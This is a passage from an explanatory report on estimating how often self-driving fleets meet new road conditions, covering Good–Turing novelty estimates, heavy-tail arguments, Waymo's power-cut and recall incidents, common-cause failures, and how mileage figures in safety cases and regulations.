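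A sensible classification scheme puts two situations in different types if the car may need to respond to them differently. A cyclist in a red jacket and one in a blue jacket can share a type, but a cyclist riding towards the car needs a separate one. The company should settle on the scheme before counting, since otherwise it could lower its novelty rate by merging types. If it revises the scheme later, it has to reclassify the earlier events before comparing rates.

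A few sorting errors can change the estimate substantially. If labellers mistakenly create a new type for one event in 1,000, the imaginary fleet's log will contain 20 false types. These would make up a third of the 60 types seen once and raise the estimate from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The opposite error is to force every event into an existing category, which makes the novelty rate zero by definition. One well-known set of US driving data has this problem because its creators chose six types in advance and assigned every event to one of them.

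### Events that come in bursts

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that events are independent, but one flooded street can produce a dozen reports in an afternoon. The log then contains a type seen 12 times, although the fleet has met the condition only once. That type doesn't count towards f₁, so the estimate is too low.

Corbet's butterfly data have the same problem, since members of a species tend to live near each other. Eriksson argues that independence is a more plausible assumption for days of trapping than for individual butterflies. A fleet operator can also use days as the unit, by recording each type of condition at most once a day and then counting the types seen on only one day.

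Suppose the imaginary fleet covered its 10 million miles in 100 days, and that besides the 60 types seen once, another 40 each came up several times but on only one day. That makes 100 types seen on only one day, so about one new type should appear the next day. The fleet drives 100,000 miles a day, so its novelty rate is about 10 per million miles, rather than 6.

Eriksson shows that the Good–Toulmin formula still works with grouped data for forecasts up to a doubling of the record, as long as the number of types that can appear in one group is limited. Without that limit, prediction can fail completely. Eriksson's example is a cave that contains every animal species, so an explorer finds either all of them or none. A Phoenix fleet's first winter in Detroit could present a somewhat similar problem, with dozens of new types appearing in the same week.

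Eriksson also gives limits on the error for grouped data. But the exact distribution of that error is still an open problem, so the ordinary 95 percent ranges don't apply. Days may not be independent either, since a storm or a road closure can last a week.

### Driving that the log doesn't represent

Even a perfectly sorted log covers only the places and times in which the fleet drove, so the Good–Turing estimate applies only to more driving of the same kind. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) give the example in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that more data from the flatlands is unlikely to contain the scenario types found in the mountains.

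Traffic also changes as people adopt new kinds of transport, which is one reason *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020) recommends continued monitoring after approval. No one could have used a log from before electric scooters became common to forecast how often cars would encounter them. Using only recent events reduces this problem but widens the margin of error, because there are fewer events to count.

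The rule for recording events can also bias the result. If a car logs an event only when it requests remote help, the log will omit every strange object that the car misclassified as something ordinary, and those may be the most important cases. A software update that reduces these requests would also lower the measured novelty rate, even if conditions on the road stayed the same.

A company can test several of these assumptions on its own log. It could use the first 5 million miles to forecast how many new types of event will appear in the next 5 million, then count how many did. It could repeat the test with the events split randomly into two halves. If the forecast works for the random halves but fails for the successive ones, the likely causes are bursts of related events or changes in the driving. Neither test would detect events that the cars never recorded.

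### Has a fleet collected enough driving?

Researchers who record human driving for use in tests have asked a similar question. An early paper, *How Much Data is Enough?* (2017), proposed a statistical method for deciding when a study has recorded enough ordinary driving, and applied it to data on how drivers follow the car ahead.

In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) criticised that method for treating each moment separately rather than as part of a whole scenario. They split the question of completeness into three parts, of which they answered only the last: whether the data contain every class of scenario, whether they show the full variety within each class, and whether they show the full variety of each basic action, such as braking.

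Researchers in one study extracted about 2,800 braking events from 60 hours of driving by 20 people, excluding braking to a full stop. They described each event by its average deceleration, change in speed and final speed. They then estimated how common each combination of the three values was, and the expected error of that estimate. The expected error falls as data are added, so a researcher can set a target error and extrapolate to see how many more events are needed to reach it.

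For one target, about 800 events were enough if deceleration was assumed to be independent of the two speeds. Without that assumption, about 28,000 were needed, ten times as many as de Gelder and colleagues had. The assumption thus changed the requirement by a factor of 35, even for something as familiar as braking. They recognised that missing classes of scenario are an unseen-species problem, like Corbet's, and left it for later work.

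Hauer and colleagues treated missing types as a coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many packets of picture cards someone must buy to complete a set. The researcher assumes there is one undiscovered type with a chosen chance of occurring, adds it to the known types, and simulates random draws until every type has appeared. If the real log is longer than nearly all of the simulated ones, the hypothetical type should have appeared by now.

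In one example, a log of 50,000 highway scenarios contained 45 types. In the simulation, 46,561 scenarios were enough for a 99 percent chance of including all 45 types and one more that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios on average. Hauer and colleagues conclude that the list of types is complete if rarer types can be ignored. Looking for a type ten times rarer would take about 513,000 scenarios.

When the hypothetical type is much rarer than all the known ones, the simulation gives nearly the same result as the rule of three, with 3 replaced by 4.6 for 99 percent confidence, and the number of known types hardly matters. Hauer and colleagues invented three of their four sets of frequencies and took the fourth from the US data with six fixed types, so their examples show how the method works more than what roads are like.

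The method also limits the frequency of each missing type separately, which can be misleading when many types are missing. With 20,000 events, a company could be 99 percent confident that its imaginary fleet had met any particular type that makes up at least 1 in 4,300 events, so the fleet's list would pass the test at that threshold. Yet the fleet would still meet about 6 new types per million miles, because many types below the threshold together make up 0.3 percent of events. A company deciding whether to stop collecting data should therefore look at the missing mass as well.

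Software testers face a similar problem, with each test run as a captured specimen and each distinct bug as a species. Eriksson uses this example to distinguish the number of bugs that exist from the number that testers will find in a given time. The analogy stops applying to a fleet after the discovery, because fixing a bug removes it from the program, while fallen power lines still occur after a car has been taught to handle them. They only move from the unseen group of types to the seen one.

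### New conditions and dangerous ones

One encounter with a condition may not be enough to prepare a car for the next. In *Blind-Spot Mass* (April 2026), Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh propose measuring the total probability of all types seen fewer than a chosen number of times. When that number is one, this is the ordinary missing mass.

They report that about 95 percent of the probability belonged to types seen fewer than five times, both in data from wearable motion sensors and in hospital records. They take the match as evidence of a general problem in machine learning. None of their data concerns driving, and the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the percentage depends on the sample size and on how finely the types are divided. The hospital data had only 275 admissions, sorted by detailed diagnosis code, so 95 percent is about 261 patients whose code appeared fewer than five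 times. A larger sample or broader codes would lower the figure. In the motion data, finer divisions by posture and intensity raised it.

The paper presents its measure as a Good–Turing method, but its results use each type's raw share of the sample. This gives any type with no examples a probability of zero, so the reported figures leave out the unseen types.

The threshold is still useful when a company applies it with the proper estimate. The chance that the next event belongs to a type seen exactly once is about 2f₂/n, by the same reasoning as before, which is 0.2 percent for the imaginary fleet. Adding the 0.3 percent for unseen types gives a 0.5 percent chance that the fleet has at most one earlier example of the next event's type.

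Pal and colleagues also suggest weighting each type of condition by the harm that could result, since a new condition may be harmless and a familiar one, such as a stopped school bus, may be dangerous. But nobody can weight an unseen type individually, so a company would have to assume an average weight for all unseen types.

If, on average, one in 1,000 of the imaginary fleet's encounters with new types killed someone, those encounters would cause 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than half the human death rate from all causes. At one in a million, they would cause almost none. The log provides a fair estimate of how often new types appear but almost no information about which of these risks is right. A company could examine how its cars behaved when they first met each type it now knows, but 60 or even several hundred harmless first encounters can't rule out a risk of one in 1,000.

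*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises a related concern about ISO 21448, a safety standard under which developers search for unknown hazards. If there are very many rare hazards, finding enough of them could cost more than any company can afford.

### Whether operators publish a novelty rate

The main public records of automated driving don't include a novelty rate. Waymo publishes crashes and miles, Tesla publishes collisions and emergency braking, and federal reports cover individual crashes. An outsider can't calculate the rate from these records because they don't show how many types of condition were seen once and how many were seen twice. A less prominent company document could contain a figure, but no operator's novelty rate has become a standard point of comparison as Waymo's crash rates have.

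Companies probably have much of the necessary data. According to Hauer and colleagues, carmakers and suppliers that develop automated driving usually keep databases of real driving that count how often each scenario type occurs in different places. A useful short disclosure would give the scheme for sorting events into types, the rule for recording an event, the miles and days covered, the number of events, and how many types appeared once, twice and so on. It would also need to list the types seen on only one day, so that readers could allow for events that occur in bursts.

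## How fast novelty declines when rare conditions are many

The Good–Turing estimate gives a fleet's novelty rate at the time of the calculation. How quickly that rate then falls depends on how many rare conditions there are. If there are only a few, the fleet will soon have met them all, but if there are a great many, the rate may hardly fall within the fleet's lifetime.

### Two fleets with the same surprise rate

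*Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk Koopman gave at a NASA workshop, compares two hypothetical cases. In both, the cars meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The company drives a billion test miles and fixes the cause of every surprise it sees.

| | Few surprises | Many surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of each kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
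| Share of kinds seen in 1 billion miles | Nearly all | 1% |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

(Koopman says only that the company with few surprises will, "with luck", have fixed everything. The 22 billion follows from the constant-rate model.)

The company with many surprises has fixed about 1,000 problems and made its cars 1 percent safer. This illustrates the heavy-tail argument, which is that if very many rare conditions together make up a substantial share of what happens, a company can't reach acceptable safety just by driving, failing and fixing each cause. Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* says that a heavy tail "could" have this effect, and the slide that introduces the idea has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The argument is therefore conditional, and a company can check whether the condition holds.

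A simple count of surprises is a poor way to tell whether rare conditions come in few kinds or many. If one company faced few kinds and another faced many, and both drove a billion miles before fixing anything, each would count about 1,000 surprises. The first company would see each kind about ten times, while the second would see about 990 kinds exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the second company's next surprise would have a 99 percent chance of being a new kind.

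If the companies fix causes as they go, the trend in surprises also distinguishes the two cases. A fleet that faces few kinds of surprise has about 63 surprises in its first 100 million miles and almost none after 500 million, while one that faces many kinds continues to have about 100 in every 100 million miles. A useful surprise metric would therefore count new kinds in each period as well as the total.

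### Decline under a power law

Koopman's examples are extreme because all the surprises in each are equally rare. Real conditions probably range from common to almost unheard of. Statisticians often model such a range with a power law, in which the number of types of condition that occur more than x times per mile is proportional to x^(−α). The index α is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a heavier tail of rare types.

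After n miles, a fleet has probably met most of the types that occur more than once in n miles, and few of the rarer ones. The number of types it has met therefore grows roughly as n^α. The novelty rate is the slope of that curve, so it falls as n^(α−1), and so does the missing mass. The table shows how many times lower the novelty rate becomes as a fleet's total mileage grows:

| Growth in total miles | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
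|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 times | 40 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 times | 251 | 32 | 4.0 |

With an α of 0.8, reducing the novelty rate tenfold would take 100,000 times the miles.

A power law of this kind implies an unlimited number of types. If the number is finite, the decline eventually becomes exponential, because a type that occurs λ times per mile has an e^(−λn) chance of still being absent after n miles. But this can take a long time. Koopman's list of 100,000 surprises is finite, yet 37 percent of them would still be unseen after 100 billion miles, which would take 480 years to drive at 4 million miles a week.

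A company can estimate α from its own log. Eriksson recommends dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of types seen at all. Corbet, the butterfly collector, had already noticed that this ratio seemed to stay constant over time, as it should under a power law. The imaginary fleet with 60 types seen once in 10 million miles would have an α of one third if its log contained 180 types. Its total number of types would then grow as follows when it had driven 1 + t times as far:

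new types = 180 × ((1 + t)^(1/3) − 1)

At 100 million miles, t is 9, the forecast is 208 new types, and the novelty rate has fallen from 6 to 1.3 per million miles. Unlike the Good–Toulmin formula, this one can be used far beyond a doubling of the record, but only if the power law still holds for types too rare to have appeared yet. The forecast is also sensitive to α, and a value of 0.4 would raise it to 272.

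### What fixing faults can guarantee

These formulas describe how often a fleet meets new conditions. A company also wants to know how often its cars will fail after it has fixed every fault found so far. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, give an upper limit on this failure rate that doesn't require knowing how rare the remaining faults are.

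Suppose a program contains a fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per mile, and engineers remove it as soon as it causes one. The chance that it is still there after t miles is e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is therefore:

λ × e^(−λt)

This is small for a large λ, because engineers have almost certainly found the fault, and also for a small λ, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the worst value is λ = 1/t, a fault expected to appear once in the driving so far. Its expected contribution is 1/(e·t). If there were N faults at the start, their combined failure rate is on average at most:

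N / (e·t)

To reach a limit equal to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet needs to drive about 34 million miles for each potentially fatal fault it started with. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would be enough for eight such faults. A thousand would require 34 billion miles, or about 160 years at 4 million miles a week.

The limit can be far above the true rate. With Koopman's 100,000 surprises and a billion miles, the limit is 37 surprises per million miles, while the true rate is just under 1. The limit also depends on N, which nobody knows for a self-driving car. Software engineers can estimate the number of faults in a conventional program from its length, but they have no comparable way to count the road conditions that a trained network would mishandle. If that number is unlimited, as in a power law, the formula gives no limit.

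In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (2003), Bishop and Bloomfield argue that the logarithms of fault rates follow a bell curve, which would make the tail lighter than a power law's. A fault deep inside a program causes a failure only if the program takes a particular series of branches, so its rate is a product of many probabilities, and such products tend towards a log-normal distribution. For complex software, this makes the limit two or three times lower. Rare road conditions may arise similarly, when several ordinary things happen together, but this is only an analogy.

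### Fixes that don't work

The limit also assumes that every fix works the first time and creates no new fault. If engineers need d failures to remove each fault, the limit becomes d times higher. Littlewood and Strigini consider new faults the more serious problem, because a bad fix can do any amount of harm. They think engineers can become confident in a fix only by running the software for a long time afterwards without the fix causing a failure.

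Mistakes in rare events are especially hard to fix in software that learns from data. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that most driving data contain almost no information about dangerous events. A network learns by estimating which small changes to its settings would improve its performance. If only one example in a million is relevant, then under their assumptions, the variance of that estimate is at least a million times higher than if the network trained on the relevant examples alone. The network also needs examples of similar situations in which the car avoided a crash, so selecting only the crashes isn't enough.

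### Adams's 5,000-year faults

The best-known data on rare faults come from Edward Adams at IBM, who in 1984 published an analysis of design errors that customers had reported between 1975 and 1980. According to Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), a third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation. (Littlewood and Strigini give the figure as a third of the faults, not of the reports.) Customers could find such faults within six years only because so many machines were running the software.

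A car driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would cover about 1.1 billion miles in 5,000 years, four times Waymo's driverless total. A single fault that caused a failure that rarely would matter little, but 1,000 such faults would together cause a failure every 1.1 million miles on average, close to the surprise rate in Koopman's example.

Adams also found that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance came from a fairly small number of faults that caused failures often and that customers found early. Many rare faults remained, but for most users it wasn't worth installing fixes for them before they caused trouble. A system with a heavy tail of rare faults can therefore still be reliable if the tail's total probability is low enough. That probability must be much lower for a car than for an office computer. Bishop and Bloomfield report that the bell-curve model fits Adams's data better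 than the power law Adams used.

### Fewer surprises per mile, more per week

IBM's customers reported many rare faults because they ran many machines, and a growing fleet likewise meets many rare conditions because it drives many miles. The number of new types of condition a fleet meets in a week is its novelty rate per mile multiplied by its weekly mileage. If the mileage grows faster than the rate falls, the company will have more new types to deal with each week, even though each mile is less likely to bring one.

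Waymo's reported plan to expand its fleet fivefold by the end of 2027 would probably do this. Suppose its weekly mileage rises steadily from 4 million miles in mid-2026 to 20 million, which would bring its total from 271 million to about 1.2 billion miles. If new conditions follow a power law, these are the changes over that period:

| α | New types per mile | New types per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% fewer | 1.5 times as many |
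| 0.5 | 53% fewer | 2.4 times as many |
| 0.8 | 26% fewer | 3.7 times as many |

New cities and snow would add to the weekly number. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay that refers to events of early 2026, Koopman attributes the rise in reported robotaxi problems to this kind of growth. More incidents are therefore not evidence that the cars are getting worse, but engineers and remote staff still have to deal with each one.

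### Coping with a condition never seen before

A car can meet something new without crashing. It can avoid a fallen wardrobe without identifying it, provided it detects a large object in its lane. If it can't determine how to proceed, it can stop somewhere safe or request help. A company whose cars do this reliably doesn't need to have seen every condition, however heavy the tail is.

Waymo's low crash rates are evidence that its cars usually handle new conditions safely. If they have met new types of condition as often as the imaginary fleet, 6 times per million miles, they have had about 1,630 such encounters in 271.3 million miles. Over that distance they had about 183 injury crashes and three serious ones. Even if new conditions caused all of these crashes, only 1 encounter in 9 led to an injury and 1 in 540 to a serious one. The real proportions would be lower, since many of the crashes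 were ordinary front-to-rear collisions. But if Waymo's cars meet new conditions only a tenth as often, the risk per encounter could be ten times as high. The crash record therefore can't show how well the cars handle new conditions unless we know how often they meet them.

Koopman agrees that coping with surprises matters more than anticipating all of them. The 2018 post says that automated vehicles must detect surprises and stay safe when they occur, and the later essay says the question was never whether a company could catch every edge case. Koopman argues that, in practice, companies rely on remote staff to handle the cases their software can't. For that to be safe, the car has to detect that it needs help, which is difficult because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The remote worker must then understand the scene, have enough time and control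 to resolve it, and not make a mistake.

Koopman's definition of an edge case is less helpful for settling the dispute. It covers anything under-represented in a car's training data, however common on the road, and Koopman adds that any mistake not due to an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. Every driving error then counts as evidence that edge cases are the problem. Testing the heavy-tail argument requires checking whether the conditions in which cars failed were new to the fleet.

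### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals along major roads. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

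Waymo had encountered dark signals before and says the same procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, but it had not faced so many at one time. The number matters because remote staff can answer only so many requests for help. If, for example, they can answer 600 an hour and normally receive 200, no car waits long. If requests rise to 1,000 an hour, the backlog grows by 400 an hour, and a car that asks for help after one hour has to wait 40 minutes.

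Waymo doesn't say how many of its cars got stuck, but *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, an article based partly on an interview with Koopman, puts the number in the hundreds. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which a car needs to reach remote staff. Some robotaxis blocked others, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately.

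Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and training for first responders.

The episode supports part of each side's argument. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could handle a dark signal. But Waymo's way of handling uncertainty depended on remote staff who could help only a limited number of cars at a time, and many cars need help at once in a city-wide emergency.

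### School buses and flooded roads

A stopped school bus is even more familiar than a dark signal. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December 2025, some of its cars stopped or began to stop for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. The cars had evidently recognised that they should stop, but they left too early. The fault was in shared software, so it could affect any car running that version. Waymo had updated all of them by the time it filed the report.

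Fixing the behaviour seems to have been harder than identifying it. Koopman cites a March 2026 article in *Wired* about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He speculates that companies may find it hard to correct bad behaviour in systems trained end to end, in which one large network handles most of the steps from camera images to steering. Whatever the cause, engineers needed more than one failure to remove this fault, so a forecast that assumed immediate fixes would have been too optimistic.

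Flooding is rarer but foreseeable. The Next Web (2026) reports that on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road and drove into the water at reduced speed instead of finding another route. Nobody was hurt. Here too, a car could detect the hazard and still respond wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car with the defect may slow but not stop on a faster road after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross.

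Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after one drove into the water. The recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system (NHTSA, 2026), and regulators estimated that all of the vehicles had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Waymo temporarily tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps, but in May it was still developing a permanent fix.

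A third recall came in July. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that Waymo's cars may enter freeway construction zones at speed because they fail to recognise the zones, give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second explanation fits Koopman's point that a combination of familiar things can be new.

None of these problems began with an object that nobody had imagined. A log with the categories "dark signal", "stopped school bus" and "flooded road" could have contained all three before the failures, so the failures might not have raised the novelty rate. This is a reason not to treat the rate as a direct measure of danger. The cases also weaken the argument that a car need only recognise a problem and respond cautiously, because cars that had already slowed or stopped still did the wrong thing. These cases may not be typical, though, because a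 failure that many cars share is more likely to lead to a recall than a strange event that happens once.

### When every car makes the same mistake

Shared failures violate the assumption in crash-rate statistics that failures are independent. Human drivers differ, so one person's decision to drive into floodwater is little help in predicting what the next driver will do. Koopman points out in the interview that computer drivers running the same software all react the same way, so a condition that makes one fail can make them all fail, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure.

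Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each has a 2 percent chance of getting stuck in a major power cut. Koopman uses the same numbers to show that even 98 percent success leaves 20 stuck cars. If the cars fail independently, the number will usually be between 11 and 29. If they all succeed or fail together, no cars will get stuck in 98 percent of power cuts, but all 1,000 will in the other 2 percent. The average is 20 in both cases, and the long-run rate per mile would be the same, but an emergency service could plan for 20 stuck cars much more easily than for 1,000.

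Dependence between cars also makes fleet mileage weaker evidence. A thousand cars driving through the same power cut are closer to one test than to a thousand. If the whole fleet passes or fails together, getting through one power cut rules out only a failure chance above 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Getting through ten would rule out a chance above 26 percent. Adding cars increases the mileage but not the number of power cuts, and it means more cars fail at once in each shared failure.

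Shared software also has an advantage, because one fix can remove a fault from every car. Waymo could apply its temporary flood measures to the entire fleet soon after one car's mistake, whereas human drivers have to learn about floodwater one at a time. This advantage depends on the fix working and on the first failure not involving hundreds of cars.

Koopman proposes a full rehearsal in San Francisco before the next large earthquake. US airports already have to hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years, with volunteers playing casualties and ambulances responding. A robotaxi company could use such an exercise to test whether its remote staff can handle a sudden surge in requests and whether its cars can clear the way for fire engines, which it can't learn from ordinary driving.

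## How mileage enters approvals and safety cases

Companies and regulators cannot wait for a fleet to drive 275 million miles without a fatality before deciding whether it may carry passengers, so they decide mostly on other evidence. They require a modest number of miles before release and use mileage as a check afterwards.

### Miles in a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe as a driverless taxi in Phoenix". The company breaks this into smaller, testable claims, for example that the car detects pedestrians at night or that it stops safely when a sensor fails. It then presents evidence for each one, which can come from simulation, track tests, engineering analysis or driving on public roads.

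UL 4600, an American safety standard for automated vehicles, is built around the safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that the standard lets whoever writes the safety case decide what "safe" means. Two companies could therefore both have complete safety cases while accepting different levels of risk.

Waymo treats a crash record as a check made afterwards, and the record is most informative if the safety case contains a forecast. If a company had forecast at most 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, it would expect no more than about 27 over 271.3 million miles, and Waymo's three serious crashes would easily support the forecast. If it had forecast at most 0.002, it would expect no more than about 0.5, and the chance of three or more would be under 2 percent. The same record would then suggest that the company had been overconfident.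 In both cases, the fleet would have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Waymo publicly compares its safety record with that of human drivers, not with the forecasts from its safety case. Outsiders can see that the record is good, but not how well Waymo predicted it. The accuracy of its predictions matters when Waymo enters a new city or introduces a new release, because it has to rely on them again.

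### "Proven in use"

Under older standards, a service record can be the main evidence for approving a part. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions in electronics and software, lets a carmaker reuse a part based on its service history, which is called a "proven in use" argument. For parts whose failure would be most dangerous, the standard requires 1.2 billion hours of service without a relevant failure. That record supports a failure rate of at most one per billion hours at 70 percent confidence, since −ln(0.3) is about 1.2.

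A part installed in 10 million cars that each drive an hour a day would reach the required 1.2 billion hours in four months. At 25 miles per hour, that is 30 billion miles. Waymo's driverless total is about 11 million hours at that speed, or 1 percent of the requirement. The argument also depends on the part and its use staying nearly the same, while Waymo keeps changing its software and adding cities.

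ISO 26262 has a second limitation for driverless cars. As Koopman and Widen explain, it deals with harm from malfunctions and implicitly assumes that a system will be safe if it works as its designers intended. But a car can misjudge an unusual junction and crash even though nothing has broken.

### ISO 21448 and a validation target

ISO 21448 covers hazards of that kind. It sorts scenarios into four groups by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to make known hazardous scenarios safe by improving the car or restricting where it drives. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios. They stop when they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

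To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the company sets an acceptance criterion, which is a limit on that risk. It then works out a validation target, such as a number of miles or hours of testing, that would show the car meets the criterion.

For example, suppose a company decides that needless hard braking may cause at most one serious-injury crash per 100 million miles. Testing this directly would take about 300 million miles without such a crash, by the rule of three. But the company might have these estimates:

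- Another vehicle is close behind in 1 of every 10 needless brakings.
- That vehicle hits the car in 1 of every 20 such cases.
- One in 50 of those collisions causes a serious injury.

Multiplying 10 by 20 by 50 gives one serious-injury crash per 10,000 needless brakings. The car is therefore allowed one needless braking every 10,000 miles, and the validation target is only 30,000 miles without one.

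The target is 10,000 times shorter because the company has assumed how often braking leads to injury. If following drivers hit the car in 1 in 5 cases instead of the assumed 1 in 20, the limit should be one needless braking per 40,000 miles and the target should be 120,000 miles. A 30,000-mile test with no needless braking would not reveal the mistake. Using near-misses as a substitute for crashes has the same weakness.

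The method also requires a known hazard. For unknown hazards, a company could set a limit on how often it still discovers a hazardous scenario. To show that it makes fewer than one such discovery per 100,000 miles, it would need to drive about 300,000 miles without one, in conditions that represent the planned service. This discovery rate is a novelty rate for dangerous conditions only, so it depends on the same sorting rules as any other novelty rate. Koopman and Widen object that the standard presumes developers can specify the car's task completely enough before deployment. That may be wrong if hazardous conditions have a heavy tail.

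### Checking the safety case in service

Companies can use the safety performance indicators in UL 4600 to notice when an assumption fails. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

A company might claim that its fleet meets at most 5 new types of condition per million miles. It would then expect no more than 10 in 2 million miles. If the claim were true, the chance of recording 20 or more would be about 1 in 300, so a count of 20 should lead the company to look for the reason without waiting for a crash. The company could also track how long cars wait for remote help. During the San Francisco power cut, this measure could have shown that Waymo's arrangements for remote help were failing, even though the crash rate would have looked normal.

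Many of these indicators can't be calculated without mileage, but a large total doesn't make up for a failed indicator. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explained its draft rules, described a safety case as including such indicators and a plan for continued monitoring.

### California's minimum mileages

California adopted new rules in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies for commercial deployment. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the total for a driverless truck at 1 million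 miles, of which at least 200,000 must be in California.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets no maximum crash rate. The department must approve a complete application if it is satisfied from the testing that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk". Covington notes that the rules don't define that term.

The table shows what a test with no police-reportable crashes would establish. It uses a human rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, the national figure for 2022. The last row is a minimum that San Francisco's transport authority proposed.

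| Test miles | Highest crash rate compatible with a clean record (95% confidence), per million miles | Chance of a clean record at the human rate | Chance at ten times the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (change to a light-vehicle permit) | 120 | 92% | 44% |
| 50,000 (one phase) | 60 | 85% | 19% |
| 100,000 (both phases) | 30 | 72% | 4% |
| 1 million (proposed) | 3 | 4% | Almost zero |

Driving 50,000 miles without a crash is compatible with a crash rate 18 times the human rate. A test of that length can still expose a very bad system, because a car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would have an 81 percent chance of crashing at least once. For trucks, 500,000 miles without a crash is compatible with a rate as high as 6 crashes per million miles, which is still above the average human rate for all vehicles. These distances are all too short to provide useful evidence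 about deaths.

To change its permit in California, a company also needs 25,000 new test miles for most light vehicles or 250,000 for heavy ones. The changes that require these miles include new areas, new types of road, a different vehicle model, different operating hours (such as starting to drive at night) and a rise of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed. The list doesn't include new software releases, so an update that changes how every car drives doesn't automatically require new test miles.

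### What California wants reported

California now requires deployed fleets to report each vehicle's automated miles every quarter, which could fill a large gap in the public record of companies other than Waymo. The companies must also send the state their federal reports of crashes in California. The state has written the June 2025 version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order into its own rules, so this requirement would remain in force if NHTSA rescinded the order.

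The rule requires total miles to be reported for each vehicle, without a breakdown by road type, weather or software version. These totals will help outsiders calculate an overall crash rate, but not check whether a fleet drives in unusually easy conditions.

California has also dropped its disengagement reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary interventions. Companies must instead report system failures, meaning malfunctions or degradation that stop the automated system from driving reliably and require a person to take over. This removes much of the noise in the old counts, but it may also leave out cases in which a driver intervenes because the system misjudged a situation while working as designed, the problem ISO 21448 addresses. Separate reports on hard braking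 may catch some of these cases.

The department receives a description of the safety case and its evidence, but not all of the evidence. It may bring in outside experts to review this material. It had proposed that companies report every material change to the safety case within ten business days, but withdrew the proposal after companies said that "material" was unclear and that the work would be burdensome. It can still request an updated description at any time.

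### Federal, international and British rules

NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes, but not to report mileage, drive a minimum number of miles or stay below a maximum crash rate. The agency doesn't approve automated driving systems before release, but it can act on defects. Koopman and Widen note that it has historically looked for patterns of failures rather than a vehicle's net risk. Waymo's school-bus recall is an example of this approach. While such a recall is open, California can immediately suspend the vehicles it covers.

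UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-related incidents after cars go on sale and report critical ones to the approval authority. It doesn't set a minimum number of test miles.

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, also require in-service reporting. They come closer to a numerical standard, suggesting one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion. Showing that a fleet meets this rate from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, this is about 750 million miles, or 3.6 years at 4 million miles a week. Manufacturers don't have to drive that distance, because the regulation lets them use other measures and methods.

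Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to monitor how authorised vehicles perform. The Act sets no minimum mileage. A fleet's record can't be compared directly with the standard, because nobody knows how many miles careful and competent drivers travel.

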